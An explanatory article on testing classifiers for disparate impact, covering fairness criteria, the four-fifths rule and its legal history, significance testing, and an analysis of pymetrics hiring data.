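# Disparate Impact Testing and Adversarial Debiasing of Classifiers

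## How classifiers come to treat groups differently

Disparate impact testing and adversarial debiasing are two methods for addressing automated decisions whose outcomes differ between demographic groups. Disparate impact testing compares how often people in each group receive a favourable outcome, such as a job interview or a loan. It grew out of US employment law in the 1960s and 1970s and applies to any selection procedure, whether a person or a computer carries it out. In adversarial debiasing, a developer trains a machine learning model alongside a second model, which predicts each person's group from the first model's output. The developer adjusts the first model until the second predicts poorly. Both methods concern protected attributes, which are characteristics such as race or sex that should not influence decisions, according to the law or the designer.

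### Scores, thresholds and errors

A classifier is a model that assigns each case to a category, such as "recommend" or "do not recommend". Most classifiers first turn facts about a person (the inputs), such as years of experience, into a score. The score should be higher the more likely the person is to have the quality the user is looking for. The user then sets a threshold, and everyone who scores above it gets the favourable outcome.

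A training algorithm produces the scoring rule from past cases. Each case has inputs and a label, which is the recorded answer, such as whether the borrower repaid. The algorithm adjusts the rule to make the scores fit the labels as closely as it can.

A confusion matrix is a table that counts the four possible results of comparing a classifier's decisions with the true labels. In an invented example, an employer scores 200 applicants, 100 from each of two groups, and later learns which were suitable for the job. Real employers rarely learn this about the people they turn away.

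| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| True positives: suitable, recommended | 40 | 16 |
| False negatives: suitable, not recommended | 10 | 4 |
| False positives: unsuitable, recommended | 10 | 16 |
| True negatives: unsuitable, not recommended | 40 | 64 |
| All applicants | 100 | 100 |

The classifier recommends 50 of the 100 people in group 1 and 32 of the 100 in group 2, so the selection rates are 50% and 32%. The base rate, the share of a group whose true label is positive, is 50% in group 1 and 20% in group 2. A lower threshold would let through more suitable people but also more unsuitable ones. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) describes this as a trade-off between the true positive rate (the share of suitable people who pass) and the true negative rate (the share of unsuitable people who do not). No threshold removes both kinds of error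 unless the scores perfectly separate suitable from unsuitable people.

### Where the gaps come from

A label often just records what somebody decided earlier, so the base rates in the table may not reflect a real difference between the two groups. Barocas and Selbst (2015) explained this problem in *Written Testimony of Solon Barocas* to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the US agency that enforces employment discrimination law. If an employer has consistently turned down graduates of women's colleges or historically Black colleges, a model trained on those decisions can learn to reject them too. If supervisors have underrated disabled workers who perform as well as their colleagues, the model is trained as if those ratings were correct. In the invented example, supervisors who underrated group 2 could have produced part of the gap between 50% and 20%, and the table would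 not show it.

Amazon trained a recruiting model on ten years of resumes from a mostly male workforce, and the model came to penalise women's resumes, according to a January 2026 report by Bains, a civil rights lawyer. The report, written for the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, argues for keeping disparate impact law.

A label can also be accurate and still measure the wrong thing. One widely used health care algorithm used patients' past spending as a proxy for their medical need. Swisher notes in *Classifying and Countering AI Proxy Discrimination*, a 2026 law review essay, that it gave Black patients lower risk scores as a result. The American health system had spent less on them, so they looked healthier than they were. The designers had to turn "need" into something measurable, and the measure they chose reflected this disparity in spending. Barocas and Selbst make the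 same point about hiring. Somebody has to define a "good" employee before a model can be built to identify one. Reasonable people will disagree about the definition, and each version may affect protected groups differently.

The makeup of the training sample can also lead a classifier to treat groups differently. Training usually minimises total errors, so the group with the most records has the most influence on the rule. Suppose 950 of 1,000 training records come from one group, and the rule is wrong for 10% of them and 40% of the other 50. It makes 115 mistakes (95 plus 20), an error rate of 11.5%. The overall rate hides that the rule is close to useless for the smaller group. Barocas and Selbst describe a firm with only a handful of older employees who excel at a job and whose backgrounds differ from those of their younger colleagues. A model will tend to value the younger employees'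 credentials and miss those of the older ones. Unrepresentative photographs may also explain why, in research that Bains cites, some facial recognition tools worked almost perfectly on lighter-skinned men but repeatedly failed on darker-skinned women.

Coarse inputs also lead classifiers to treat groups differently. An employer that relies on the reputation of an applicant's university learns little about the applicant's skills. If members of a protected group attend famous universities less often, the employer will struggle to distinguish the capable members from other applicants.

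Classifiers can also treat groups differently through proxies, which are inputs that carry information about a protected attribute without naming it. The company Evolv built a tool to predict which employees would soon quit, and found that the distance between home and workplace was one of the best predictors. Distance also correlates with race, because American neighbourhoods are segregated. Evolv dropped it, but according to Barocas and Selbst, other companies kept using it for the same purpose. This case is harder than the ones above because commuting distance really did predict turnover, so better records would not fix the problem. Barocas and Selbst concede that there is no obvious way to decide how strong a link to race is too strong, or how much predictive value would excuse it.

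### Why deleting the attribute is not enough

The usual first suggestion is to remove race or sex from the inputs, which researchers call "fairness through unawareness". Stanford's course text *Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making* calls it the folk theory of fair machine learning. Much of its appeal is that anyone can check it by reading the list of inputs. In 2019 the US housing department proposed protecting housing algorithms from disparate impact claims if they used no protected attributes or close proxies, but it left this out of its final rule.

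Deleting the group column from a model's inputs doesn't remove the information, because the other inputs together still contain it. Hardt and colleagues call this redundant encodings. For example, suppose a town has two districts and two groups of equal size, with 80% of group 1 living in the north and 80% of group 2 in the south. A lender's model that has no group column, but approves northerners and rejects southerners, approves 80% of group 1 and 20% of group 2. Guessing a person's group from the district alone would be right 80% of the time. A second clue, perhaps the school a person attended, might be just as informative. If it is unrelated to district within each group, the two clues agree for 68% of people (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), and for those people the guess is right 94% of the time (0.64 ÷ 0.68). Real models may use hundreds of inputs, and Swisher lists commuting distance, gaps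 in employment and word choice in application materials among the inputs that hiring tools use.

Deleting the obvious proxies as well helps only partly. Prince and Schwarcz, in *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data* (2020), argue that when the protected attribute is itself predictive, a model without the intuitive proxies will use less intuitive ones. Proxies are especially hard to remove from text. For *Bias in Bios* (2019), researchers trained classifiers to identify people's occupations from short biographies. In one version they removed first names and gendered words such as "he", "her" and "mrs". Some of the remaining words still acted as proxies for gender, and the researchers had to examine which ones.

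An organisation that deletes group membership from all its records, not just from the model's inputs, cannot compute selection rates by group, so it cannot test for disparate impact.

### Four definitions of fairness

If a classifier's inputs do not show whether it treats groups differently, its outputs can be examined instead. Researchers have proposed many criteria for doing this, and four recur throughout the literature. In the formulas below, A is the person's group, Y is the true label (1 for suitable, 0 for unsuitable), Ŷ is the classifier's decision (1 for recommended) and R is the score. P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1) means "the probability of a recommendation, among people in group 1".

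**Demographic parity** asks for equal selection rates:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 2)

The invented classifier fails demographic parity because it recommends 50% of one group and 32% of the other. The ratio of the two rates is 0.64, below the 0.8 threshold for scrutiny under the four-fifths rule, a US rule of thumb. Hardt and colleagues object to demographic parity for two reasons. An employer could satisfy it by choosing carefully in one group and carelessly in the other, so long as the percentages match. And where base rates differ, it rules out a perfect classifier, which in the example would recommend 50 people from one group and 20 from the other. The second objection depends on the quality of the labels, however, because if prejudice produced the 20, a classifier that matched the labels perfectly would reproduce that prejudice.

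**Equalized odds**, which Hardt and colleagues put forward instead, compares like with like. Suitable people should have the same chance of a recommendation whichever group they belong to, and so should unsuitable people:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, Y = y) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 2, Y = y), for y = 0 and y = 1

The invented classifier passes here. It recommends 40 of 50 suitable people in group 1 and 16 of 20 in group 2, which is 80% in each group. Its false positive rate, the share of unsuitable people it recommends, is 10 of 50 in group 1 and 16 of 80 in group 2, or 20% in each.

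**Equal opportunity** keeps only the half of this that concerns suitable people:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, Y = 1) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 2, Y = 1)

In lending, where *The Fairness of Credit Scoring Models* (2022) applies these criteria, it means that people who would repay a loan have the same chance of getting one in either group. The criterion does not restrict how the lender treats people who would default.

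**Calibration** concerns the score. A given score should mean the same probability of the outcome in every group:

P(Y = 1 | R = r, A = 1) = P(Y = 1 | R = r, A = 2), for every score r

If 70% of the people in group 1 with a certain score are suitable, then 70% of the people in group 2 with that score should be suitable too. Course notes from Carnegie Mellon University describe this as a very weak requirement, but add that some systems violate it. The invented classifier violates it if we treat its recommendation as a score with two values. Of the applicants it recommends, 80% are suitable in group 1 (40 of 50), but only 50% are in group 2 (16 of 32).

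The same 200 decisions pass two of these criteria and fail the other two. Some conflict of this kind is generally unavoidable when base rates differ. All four criteria use only the decisions or scores, the group and, except for demographic parity, the label. Hardt and colleagues call such measures "oblivious" and prove that two situations can match on all these statistics even though the gap arose in different ways, one of which may seem fair and the other not.

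### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

The main distinction in US law is between disparate treatment and disparate impact. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected attribute, as when an employer refuses to hire women. Disparate impact means that a rule that is neutral on its face has an unjustified, disproportionate effect on a protected group. A Stanford AI Lab blog post gives the example of a strength test for mathematics teachers, which would exclude more women than men even though the job does not require strength.

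The Supreme Court recognised disparate impact in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). Duke Power ran a power station in North Carolina where Black employees worked only in the labour department, whose best-paid job paid less than the worst-paid job in any other department. In 1955 the company began requiring a high school diploma for jobs above labourer. On 2 July 1965, the day Title VII, the employment section of the Civil Rights Act, took effect, it began requiring the diploma for transfers out of the labour department and introduced two aptitude tests. Thirteen Black labourers sued the following year (Garrow, 2014, *Toward a Definitive History of Griggs v. Duke Power Co*).

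None of the new requirements mentioned race, but they disadvantaged Black candidates more than white ones. In the 1960 census, 34% of white men in North Carolina had finished high school, compared with 18% of Black men. In another case, the EEOC had found that 58% of white candidates and 6% of Black candidates passed a set of tests that included the two Duke Power used. White employees without diplomas who had got their jobs before the rule continued to do them satisfactorily.

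The trial judge found the requirements reasonable, and an appeals panel upheld them by two votes to one. The Supreme Court unanimously reversed, holding that Title VII also forbids practices that are "fair in form, but discriminatory in operation". If a requirement excluded Black workers, the employer had to show that it was related to job performance, whatever the employer's intentions, and Duke Power could not. Employers could still use tests that predict job performance, even when groups pass at different rates. According to Garrow, the workers' own lawyer, Jack Greenberg, had told the justices that "we would not be here today" if failing a properly validated test showed that his clients could not do the job.

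An aptitude test with a pass mark is a simple classifier, with a score and a threshold, and Duke Power had no evidence that its scores tracked the right label. The distinction from *Griggs* applies fairly directly to software. A lender that feeds race into its model, or picks a proxy in order to exclude people, risks a claim of disparate treatment. Most cases are less clear. Swisher points out that a statistical optimisation process has no intent for a court to find, although the people who build or deploy it may have one, which leaves disparate impact as the more promising route for many complaints. Machine learning papers often use "disparate impact" more loosely, to mean only the ratio or gap in selection rates. In law, the gap is only the first step in a claim, and the employer can still try to justify it.

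Disparate impact testing compares outcomes across groups. It would have flagged Duke Power's requirements from the pass rates alone, but it would not have explained the gap or changed the tests. Adversarial debiasing changes how a model is trained. It is meant to reduce the group information that remains in the model's output after the developer deletes the group attribute, including information from proxies that nobody thought to look for. It does not measure how many people from each group get the job once the model is in use, when the applicants may differ from those in the training records. A developer who has used it still has to compare outcomes across groups, and an employer who finds an unjustified gap still has to change the model or how the decision is made.

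## Comparing selection rates between groups

A disparate impact test needs only the number of people in each group who applied and the number who got the favourable outcome. The usual calculation comes from US employment regulators, whose term "adverse impact" means much the same as disparate impact. In the EEOC's *Adoption of Questions and Answers To Clarify and Provide a Common Interpretation* (1979), five federal agencies described four steps. The tester calculates each group's selection rate, finds the group with the highest rate, divides every other group's rate by that one to get its impact ratio, and checks whether any ratio is below four-fifths, or 0.8. Most testers now also check whether the gap could be due to chance.

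### From counts to a ratio

Suppose a screening classifier recommends 240 of 400 applicants from group A and 45 of 100 from group B.

Selection rate, group A: 240 ÷ 400 = 60%

Selection rate, group B: 45 ÷ 100 = 45%

Impact ratio: 45 ÷ 60 = 0.75

The ratio is below 0.8, so the four-fifths rule flags the classifier for a closer look.

Deciding whom to count as an applicant can be harder than calculating the selection rate. The agencies count anyone who has shown an interest in being considered and hasn't withdrawn, but that definition doesn't fit some newer tools. Raghavan and Kim, in *Limitations of the “Four-Fifths Rule” and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness* (2024), describe software that searches a platform's profiles and sends a recruiter the ten best matches. Nobody has applied, so the pool could be everyone on the platform, everyone in the industry or everyone with the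 right qualifications, and each choice may give a different ratio. An employer can also change the pool, for example by discouraging women from applying. Perhaps only the strongest women will then apply, and their selection rate will look acceptable.

The reference group is the one with the highest selection rate, which isn't necessarily the largest group. In the agencies' example, an employer hires 60% of white applicants, 51% of Black applicants, 48% of Hispanic applicants and 45% of American Indian applicants. The impact ratios for the last three groups are 0.85, 0.80 and 0.75, so only the American Indian ratio falls below the four-fifths threshold.

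The agencies compared racial groups with each other and men with women, but saw no need to compare combinations such as Black women and white men. They thought a procedure that was neutral on race and on sex was unlikely to affect a subgroup. However, such a procedure can still put a subgroup at a disadvantage. If 100 people from each of four subgroups apply, and a classifier selects 60 white women, 60 Black men, 40 white men and 40 Black women, the selection rate is 50% for men, women, Black applicants and white applicants, but Black women are selected at two-thirds the rate of white women. The EEOC's *Select Issues* (2023), guidance on algorithmic hiring tools, did cover combinations, with Asian women as its example.

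### Could the gap be chance?

Even if a classifier gave both groups the same chance, their selection rates would differ a little by luck. The two-proportion z-test compares the observed gap with the gap that luck would typically produce:

z = (p₁ − p₂) ÷ √[ p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂) ]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two selection rates, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of applicants, and p is the pooled rate, the total number selected divided by the total number of applicants. By convention, a z above 1.96 or below −1.96 is statistically significant at the 5% level. If the groups had equal chances, a gap that large would occur less than 5% of the time.

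In the example, the pooled rate is 285 ÷ 500, or 0.57. The denominator is about 0.055, so z is 0.15 ÷ 0.055, or about 2.7. Chance alone would produce a gap at least this large less than 1% of the time.

If group B has only 20 applicants and the classifier recommends 9 of them, the selection rate is still 45% and the impact ratio is still 0.75, but z drops to about 1.3. Chance would produce a gap this big about 18% of the time. One more recommendation in group B would raise the ratio to 0.83, above the four-fifths threshold. The agencies gave a similar example in 1979, where an employer hires 16 of 80 white applicants and 3 of 20 Black applicants. The ratio is 0.75, but if one job had gone to a Black applicant instead of a white one, the Black selection rate would have been higher than the white rate. The agencies said they would not normally act on numbers like these unless the pattern continued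 over time.

A z of 1.3 doesn't show that the classifier treats the groups equally, because with 20 people in group B, the test would miss many real disparities.

The z-test relies on an approximation that is inaccurate when the counts are very small. The usual advice is to switch to Fisher's exact test if equal treatment would put fewer than about five people in any of the four cells (selected and rejected, in each group). Fisher's test holds the totals fixed and calculates the exact probability of each possible split. Raghavan and Kim imagine a firm that hires 3 of 10 men and 2 of 10 women, for a ratio of 0.67, which fails the four-fifths rule. If the firm had picked five of the 20 people at random, it would have hired two or fewer women half the time, so the result is essentially no evidence that it treats men and women differently.

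They contrast it with a firm that hires 30 of 100 men and 20 of 100 women, where they find the same ratio more meaningful. They are right, but 100 applicants per group is still too few to make this difference significant at the 5% level (z is about 1.6).

The chi-squared test, also common, gives the same answer as the z-test when there are two groups, because its statistic is z squared. It can disagree with Fisher's test when the result is close to the significance threshold. In a San Francisco case decided in 2016, one side's expert found no significant disparity with Fisher's test, while the other side's expert found one with chi-squared.

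### Is the gap big enough to matter?

With enough data, almost any difference becomes statistically significant. If a classifier selects 50% of 100,000 people in one group and 49.5% of 100,000 in another, the impact ratio is 0.99 and z is about 2.2. Lawyers and statisticians use the term "practical significance" for the separate question of whether a difference of half a percentage point matters.

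The impact ratio is one measure of practical significance, but it can hide a large difference in rejection rates when nearly everyone passes. Suppose a background check clears 99% of group A and 97% of group B. The ratio is 0.98, well above 0.8, yet the check rejects 3% of group B and only 1% of group A, a threefold difference. With 1,000 applicants in each group, z would be about 3.2, so chance would rarely produce a gap this large.

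The agencies anticipated this problem with the example of an employer that rejects anyone with an arrest record. In their illustration, this policy disqualifies 10% of Hispanic people and 4% of non-Hispanic white people nationwide. The selection rates are therefore 90% and 96%, and their ratio of 0.94 passes. The agencies said they would still treat the policy as having an adverse impact, because the sample was large and Hispanic applicants were two and a half times as likely to be disqualified.

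The reverse happens when very few applicants are selected. Raghavan and Kim compare an employer that hires 2% of white applicants and 1.5% of Black applicants with one that hires 90% and 73%. The first employer fails the four-fifths rule because the ratio of its rates is 0.75, although they differ by only half a percentage point. The second passes with a ratio of 0.81 and a gap of 17 points. Raghavan and Kim doubt that the first is the greater threat to equal opportunity, and it's hard to disagree without knowing more about the jobs.

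US courts disagree on whether a statistically significant gap must also be large. Among federal appeals courts, the First Circuit accepted a 1% difference in selection rates as enough to require an employer to answer a claim, whereas the Fifth Circuit had dismissed a 4.5% difference as trivial. Tobia, in *Disparate Statistics* (2017), argues that courts use "practical significance" to mean both confidence that the disparity is real and whether it is large enough to matter legally. Tobia thinks courts should consider only confidence at the start of a case, because disparate impact law sets no minimum size, and should consider size later, when the employer tries to justify the practice. The drawback is that large employers would have to defend very small gaps, because they have enough applicants for a test to detect them.

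### Comparing scores

These comparisons assume a yes-or-no decision, but most classifiers produce a score first. A tester can compare the groups' average scores, usually by dividing the gap by the standard deviation (a measure of how spread out the scores are) and using a t-test, which is the counterpart of the z-test for comparing averages. It also helps to repeat the selection-rate comparison at several thresholds, because the ratio can change a lot. In this invented example, each group's scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10, and the average is 60 in group A and 55 in group B.

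| Threshold | Group A selected | Group B selected | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 93.3% | 84.1% | 0.90 |
| 60 | 50.0% | 30.9% | 0.62 |
| 75 | 6.7% | 2.3% | 0.34 |

The scores are the same in every row. An employer could report the ratio at a threshold of 45, pass the four-fifths rule, and then interview people in order of score, which would mostly favour group A. As Raghavan and Kim point out, passing at an early screening stage can hide the later effects of unequal scores. If the employer only ranks people, a ratio calculated at a threshold doesn't describe how it uses the tool.

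### Where four-fifths came from

According to the blog post *Shortcomings of the 80% Rule* (2009), a panel of 32 professionals framed the four-fifths rule in 1971 for California's Fair Employment Practice Commission, which published it in guidelines in October 1972. Watkins and Chen (2024), in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*, found no official reason for choosing 80%, but they did find an anecdotal account of the drafters' meeting that describes the figure as a compromise between people who wanted 70% and people who wanted 90%. The drafters also wanted a significance test, but they didn't think the commission's staff could run one. The simple ratio would come first, and a selection procedure that passed it would need no further statistical testing.

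The rule had reached the federal government by 1974, when the office overseeing federal contractors' employment practices used it in a memo as a trigger for closer scrutiny. Federal agencies had conflicting guidelines on employment tests until 25 August 1978, when four of them adopted a common set, the EEOC's *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (1978). The EEOC was then facing up to 80,000 investigations a year, by one estimate, and needed a way to pick out the serious ones.

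Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate will "generally be regarded by the Federal enforcement agencies as evidence of adverse ...". A rate above that threshold generally will not. Under the same paragraph, smaller gaps can still count if they are both statistically and practically significant, or if the employer has discouraged people in the group from applying. Larger gaps may not count if they are based on small numbers, or if a recruitment drive has made the applicant pool unusual.

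The four-fifths rule was a way for regulators to decide what to investigate. The agencies wrote in 1979 that it was "not intended as a legal definition", and the Supreme Court said in 1988 that it had been only a rule of thumb for the courts. Judges generally prefer significance tests. Raghavan and Kim summarize the case law as allowing a court to find a disparate impact when the ratio of selection rates is above 0.8, and to find none when it is below.

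### How the rule became a formula

Computer scientists took up the rule in the 2010s, when they needed a definition of discrimination that they could compute. The most influential version comes from Feldman, Friedler and colleagues (2014), in *Certifying and removing disparate impact*. They define a data set as having disparate impact if

P(C = YES | X = 0) ÷ P(C = YES | X = 1) ≤ 0.8

where C is the decision, X = 1 is the majority group and X = 0 is the minority group. They were open about what this leaves out. They note that disparate impact is not in itself illegal, that the Supreme Court had resisted a "rigid mathematical formula" for it, and that their definition takes no account of statistical significance.

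Feldman and colleagues' main result connects the ratio to how easily someone could guess a person's group. In the first worked example, suppose you know only whether the classifier recommended each person, and you guess "group A" for everyone it recommended and "group B" for everyone else. You will be wrong about the 40% of group A that it turned down and the 45% of group B that it recommended. The average of these two rates, which they call the balanced error rate, is 42.5%. Guessing by coin flip would give an error rate of 50%, so knowing the decisions helps a little in guessing a person's group.

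If β is the minority group's selection rate, the impact ratio is 0.8 or lower exactly when the balanced error rate of this guess is no higher than

1/2 − β/8

With β at 0.45, that cut-off is about 44.4%, and 42.5% is below it.

A tester can check data for possible disparate impact before anyone builds a classifier by training a model to predict each person's group from all the other inputs. If even the best possible predictor has an error rate above the cut-off, no classifier using only those inputs can fail the 80% test on that data. Feldman and colleagues tried three classifiers on data sets that had passed this check, and none produced a disparate impact. Adversarial debiasing relies on a similar idea, that a model which cannot predict the group has found no group information to use.

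The check has two weaknesses. A tester with a poor predictor may miss information that a better predictor would find. When the selection rate is very low, the guarantee is weak because the cut-off is so close to 50% (49.8% at a selection rate of 1.5%). Feldman and colleagues noticed that a company could exploit this by interviewing many minority applicants without hiring them, which would lower the selection rate and make discrimination harder to detect.

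### What the formula lost

Watkins and Chen accept that the ratio is easy to compute, but they object to calling it "disparate impact" because a single ratio cannot represent a whole body of law. They trace how the regulators' wording turned into the formula and find that its meaning changed. The formula turns what was "generally regarded as evidence" into a definition and extends an employment rule to any decision. It also compares two racial groups instead of several, and uses the majority group in place of the group with the highest rate.

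The last change can reverse the result. If an employer selects 40% of the majority and 60% of a minority, the formula gives 1.5 and raises no flag. The federal rule divides the majority's rate by the higher minority rate, which gives 0.67 and raises a flag. Some later versions fix this by flagging any ratio outside the range 0.8 to 1.25.

The formula spread through free software for checking models. The toolkits that Watkins and Chen surveyed had more than 600,000 downloads by February 2022. One of them, Aequitas, also applied the 0.8 to 1.25 range to measures such as false positive rates, for which no regulator had proposed it. The hiring company pymetrics described 0.80 as a legal requirement in its toolkit, Audit-AI. Microsoft was more careful and suggested no threshold in Fairlearn, but Watkins and Chen found a data scientist who therefore borrowed the 80% figure from an IBM toolkit.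 Watkins and Chen concede that it is hard to prove how much of this Feldman and colleagues' paper caused.

*Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) still shows this confusion, calling the four-fifths rule the "dominant legal test" for adverse impact in the United States. The ratio is also used far outside hiring. *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification* (El Kacemi, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag, 2026) reports it for a model that predicts which human rights an applicant to the European Court of Human Rights says a state has violated. The paper uses the ratio only as a supplementary measure, which seems wise because, unlike being selected for a job, a "yes" from this model isn't clearly good for anyone.

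### When developers aim for the ratio

A regulator calculates an impact ratio from what happened to real applicants. A developer can instead build the ratio into training by having the algorithm search for the most accurate model whose ratio is at least 0.8. Raghavan and Kim think this practice causes most of the problems. The algorithm will find such a model if it can, but the developer may never learn why the groups' selection rates differed or which other models were available. Industrial psychologists have long calculated the ratio before putting a test into use, but they typically use their judgement to weigh it against other evidence about the test.

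A developer can also raise the ratio without making the classifier fairer. In the worked example, the developer could add 20 very strong candidates from group B to the test data. If the classifier recommends all of them, group B's selection rate rises to 65 of 120, or 54%, and the ratio goes from 0.75 to 0.90, although real applicants will fare exactly as they did before. A developer who has to pass a significance test can use a small data set, where few gaps are significant. Even an honest result applies only to the data behind it, so a model that passes in New York may fail in Atlanta, or in New York a few years later.

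Watkins and Chen describe this as a case of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim for it. They worry that companies will treat a passing ratio as proof of compliance and skip the more expensive work of finding out what is wrong. The fear is reasonable, but they acknowledge having no data yet on how the toolkits have affected people.

The impact ratio also doesn't depend on whether the classifier is accurate. A lottery that picks 30% of each group passes perfectly. *Facets of Disparate Impact* (Briscoe and Gebremedhin, 2024) therefore proposes comparing the number of people the classifier selects from each group with the number it should have selected according to the labels. In the earlier confusion matrix of 200 applicants, where the impact ratio was 0.64, group 1 had 50 suitable applicants and the classifier recommended 50 people. Group 2 had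 only 20 suitable applicants, but the classifier recommended 32. By this measure, the classifier slightly favored group 2, though that conclusion depends on the labels being accurate.

### The case for a cheap first screen

The ratio doesn't depend on labels, which is also the best reason to keep it. Raghavan and Kim point out that an employer never learns how the people it rejected would have performed, so nobody can calculate true error rates for all the applicants. Selection rates can be calculated without that information. If past discrimination has corrupted the labels, a measure that relies on them can miss the problem, while a gap in selection rates will still show up.

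The agencies also argued in 1979 that when few people are selected, a significance test will often fail to confirm even a large, real difference. A simple ratio at least prompts a closer look. It is also easy to calculate, and anyone with four numbers can check it.

How often the four-fifths rule gives the wrong result depends heavily on the amount of data. *An Analysis of the EEOCC “Four-Fifths” Rule*, an early study in *Management Science*, found that the rule could produce many false alarms and miss many real disparities. By a rough calculation, if two groups of 50 people each have a true selection rate of 50%, chance will push the ratio of the lower observed rate to the higher one below 0.8 about a quarter of the time. If the true rates are instead 60% and 45%, a real disparity, the ratio will still be at least 0.8 more than a third of the time.

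Those error rates are tolerable in a first screen, though not in a verdict, provided that somebody follows up the flags and doesn't treat a pass as conclusive. In practice, that means reporting the raw counts and a significance test next to the ratio, and comparing rejection rates as well when most people pass. Raghavan and Kim want more from developers, who usually have labels for their training data: pre-release audits that check whether a score means the same thing in each group and whether the model is equally accurate for each. The EEOC's 2023 guidance suggested that employers buying a hiring tool ask the vendor whether it relied on the four-fifths rule or on a standard that courts often use, such as statistical significance.

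## Testing a classifier in use

Anyone testing a classifier that employers already use must decide whether to combine different jobs, which stage of hiring to look at, who counts as an applicant, what dates to cover and where to get information about race and sex. These choices can determine whether the classifier passes the four-fifths rule. Some of the best evidence comes from pymetrics, a company whose software screened job applicants for large employers.

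### The pymetrics records

Applicants to pymetrics's clients played online games meant to measure traits such as planning, altruism and willingness to take risks. For each client, pymetrics trained a classifier to distinguish the gameplay of at least 50 current employees in the role from that of random people in its database. The classifier scored each applicant from 0 to 1, with scores above 0.5 labeled "recommend" and scores below 0.5 labeled "do not recommend".

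Bommasani, Bana and colleagues analysed pymetrics' records from December 2018 to December 2022 in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026). The records cover 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers. Under the data agreement, pymetrics could not edit or veto the research.

With all the applications pooled, the classifiers recommended 58.3% of white applicants, 56.8% of Hispanic applicants, 53.3% of Asian applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. The lowest impact ratio is 0.90 (52.5 ÷ 58.3), well above 0.8. Researchers at pymetrics had already published a pooled analysis in which they also found nothing to prompt scrutiny.

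Bommasani and colleagues then tested each position separately. They counted a position as having an adverse impact if the ratio was below 0.8 and the gap was statistically significant. They excluded positions where fewer than 30 applicants had reported their race. Of the 772 positions left to test for Black applicants, 10.6% had an adverse impact. These positions received 25.9% of all applications from Black applicants, or about 40,000. For Asian applicants, 5.3% of 883 positions had an adverse impact, and those positions received 14.7% of all applications from Asian applicants.

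If every group had been recommended for these positions at the rate of the most selected group, another 11,513 applications from Black applicants and 29,320 from Asian applicants would have been recommended. Those figures are probably a little high, because the researchers picked the positions with the largest gaps, and chance will have widened some of those gaps.

### How pooling hides a gap

Stanford HAI's research summary *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* gives the example of a tool that often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs and rarely for finance jobs, two patterns that cancel out when averaged.

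Pooling can even hide a gap that runs in the same direction in every job. In this invented example, group B does worse in both jobs:

| | Group A recommended | Group B recommended | Group B's rate ÷ group A's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 160 of 200 (80%) | 480 of 800 (60%) | 0.75 |
| Finance | 320 of 800 (40%) | 60 of 200 (30%) | 0.75 |
| Both jobs | 480 of 1,000 (48%) | 540 of 1,000 (54%) | 1.13 |

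Group B looks better off overall because most of its members applied for the warehouse job, which has a higher acceptance rate. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox.

Pooling can hide a gap most simply through dilution, when a few positions with large gaps are combined with many that have small ones. Dilution probably explains much of the pymetrics result. Before correction for the number of tests, 136 positions had an adverse impact on Black applicants and only 17 on white applicants, so few large gaps in the other direction could cancel them out.

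Grouping the positions by occupation still hid most of the adverse impact. In computing and mathematical jobs, the ratio for Black applicants was 0.81, which passes the 0.8 threshold, but one in six of the 48 positions tested had an adverse impact. Architecture and engineering was the only occupation group below 0.8, at 0.65 for Black applicants and 0.79 for Asian applicants, with at most ten positions tested for each.

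Bommasani and colleagues argue that the position is the right unit of analysis because US guidelines were written to examine one employer's selection for a job. That seems right where there are enough applicants, since people apply to particular jobs and not to the average of all 1,746. But positions with few applicants drop out of the analysis. For those, a tester could combine similar jobs at the same employer, provided the report states which jobs were combined.

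Testing each position separately still misses what happens to someone who applies to several jobs. About 10% of people who applied to four positions were recommended for none of them. If each application had independently had a 41.8% chance of rejection, the overall average, the figure would have been about 3%. The researchers' own comparison, which used each position's actual rejection rate, also found more repeated rejection than chance would produce. One likely reason is that pymetrics reused a person's game results for up to 330 days, so similar models kept scoring the same gameplay. Comparing racial groups would not reveal this problem, because it can affect people in any group.

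### Correcting for hundreds of tests

Testing 772 positions at the 5% significance level would produce about 39 significant gaps by chance, even if every classifier treated the groups equally. Also requiring a ratio below 0.8 would remove some of these false alarms, but not all.

Bommasani and colleagues used the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged results. The tester ranks the p-values (the probability of a gap at least that large if the groups had equal chances) from smallest to largest. With m tests, the tester compares the p-value in place k with

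0.05 × k ÷ m

and finds the last one that is no larger than its limit. That result and every one ranked before it count as significant.

Suppose five positions have p-values of 0.001, 0.012, 0.028, 0.045 and 0.30. Their limits are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05. The third p-value is the last one within its limit, so the tester flags the first three positions. Without the correction, the tester would also flag the fourth, because 0.045 is below 0.05.

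In the pymetrics data, the correction reduced the share of positions with an adverse impact on Black applicants from 17.6% to 10.6%. For Hispanic applicants, the share fell from 6.1% to 0.8%, so most of the uncorrected results for this group could easily have been due to chance. The uncorrected figures are still useful to an agency deciding which employers to investigate, because it may accept more false alarms in order to miss fewer real problems.

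### The 2021 audit of the same company

Five years earlier, pymetrics had done well in an outside audit. *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, 2021) reported on the audit, which pymetrics had funded, and its co-authors included pymetrics staff. The company said that it tested each model against the four-fifths rule before release and retrained it until it passed. According to *Algorithm Audits*, the auditors' own summary, their main task in the summer of 2020 was to check whether the source code did this.

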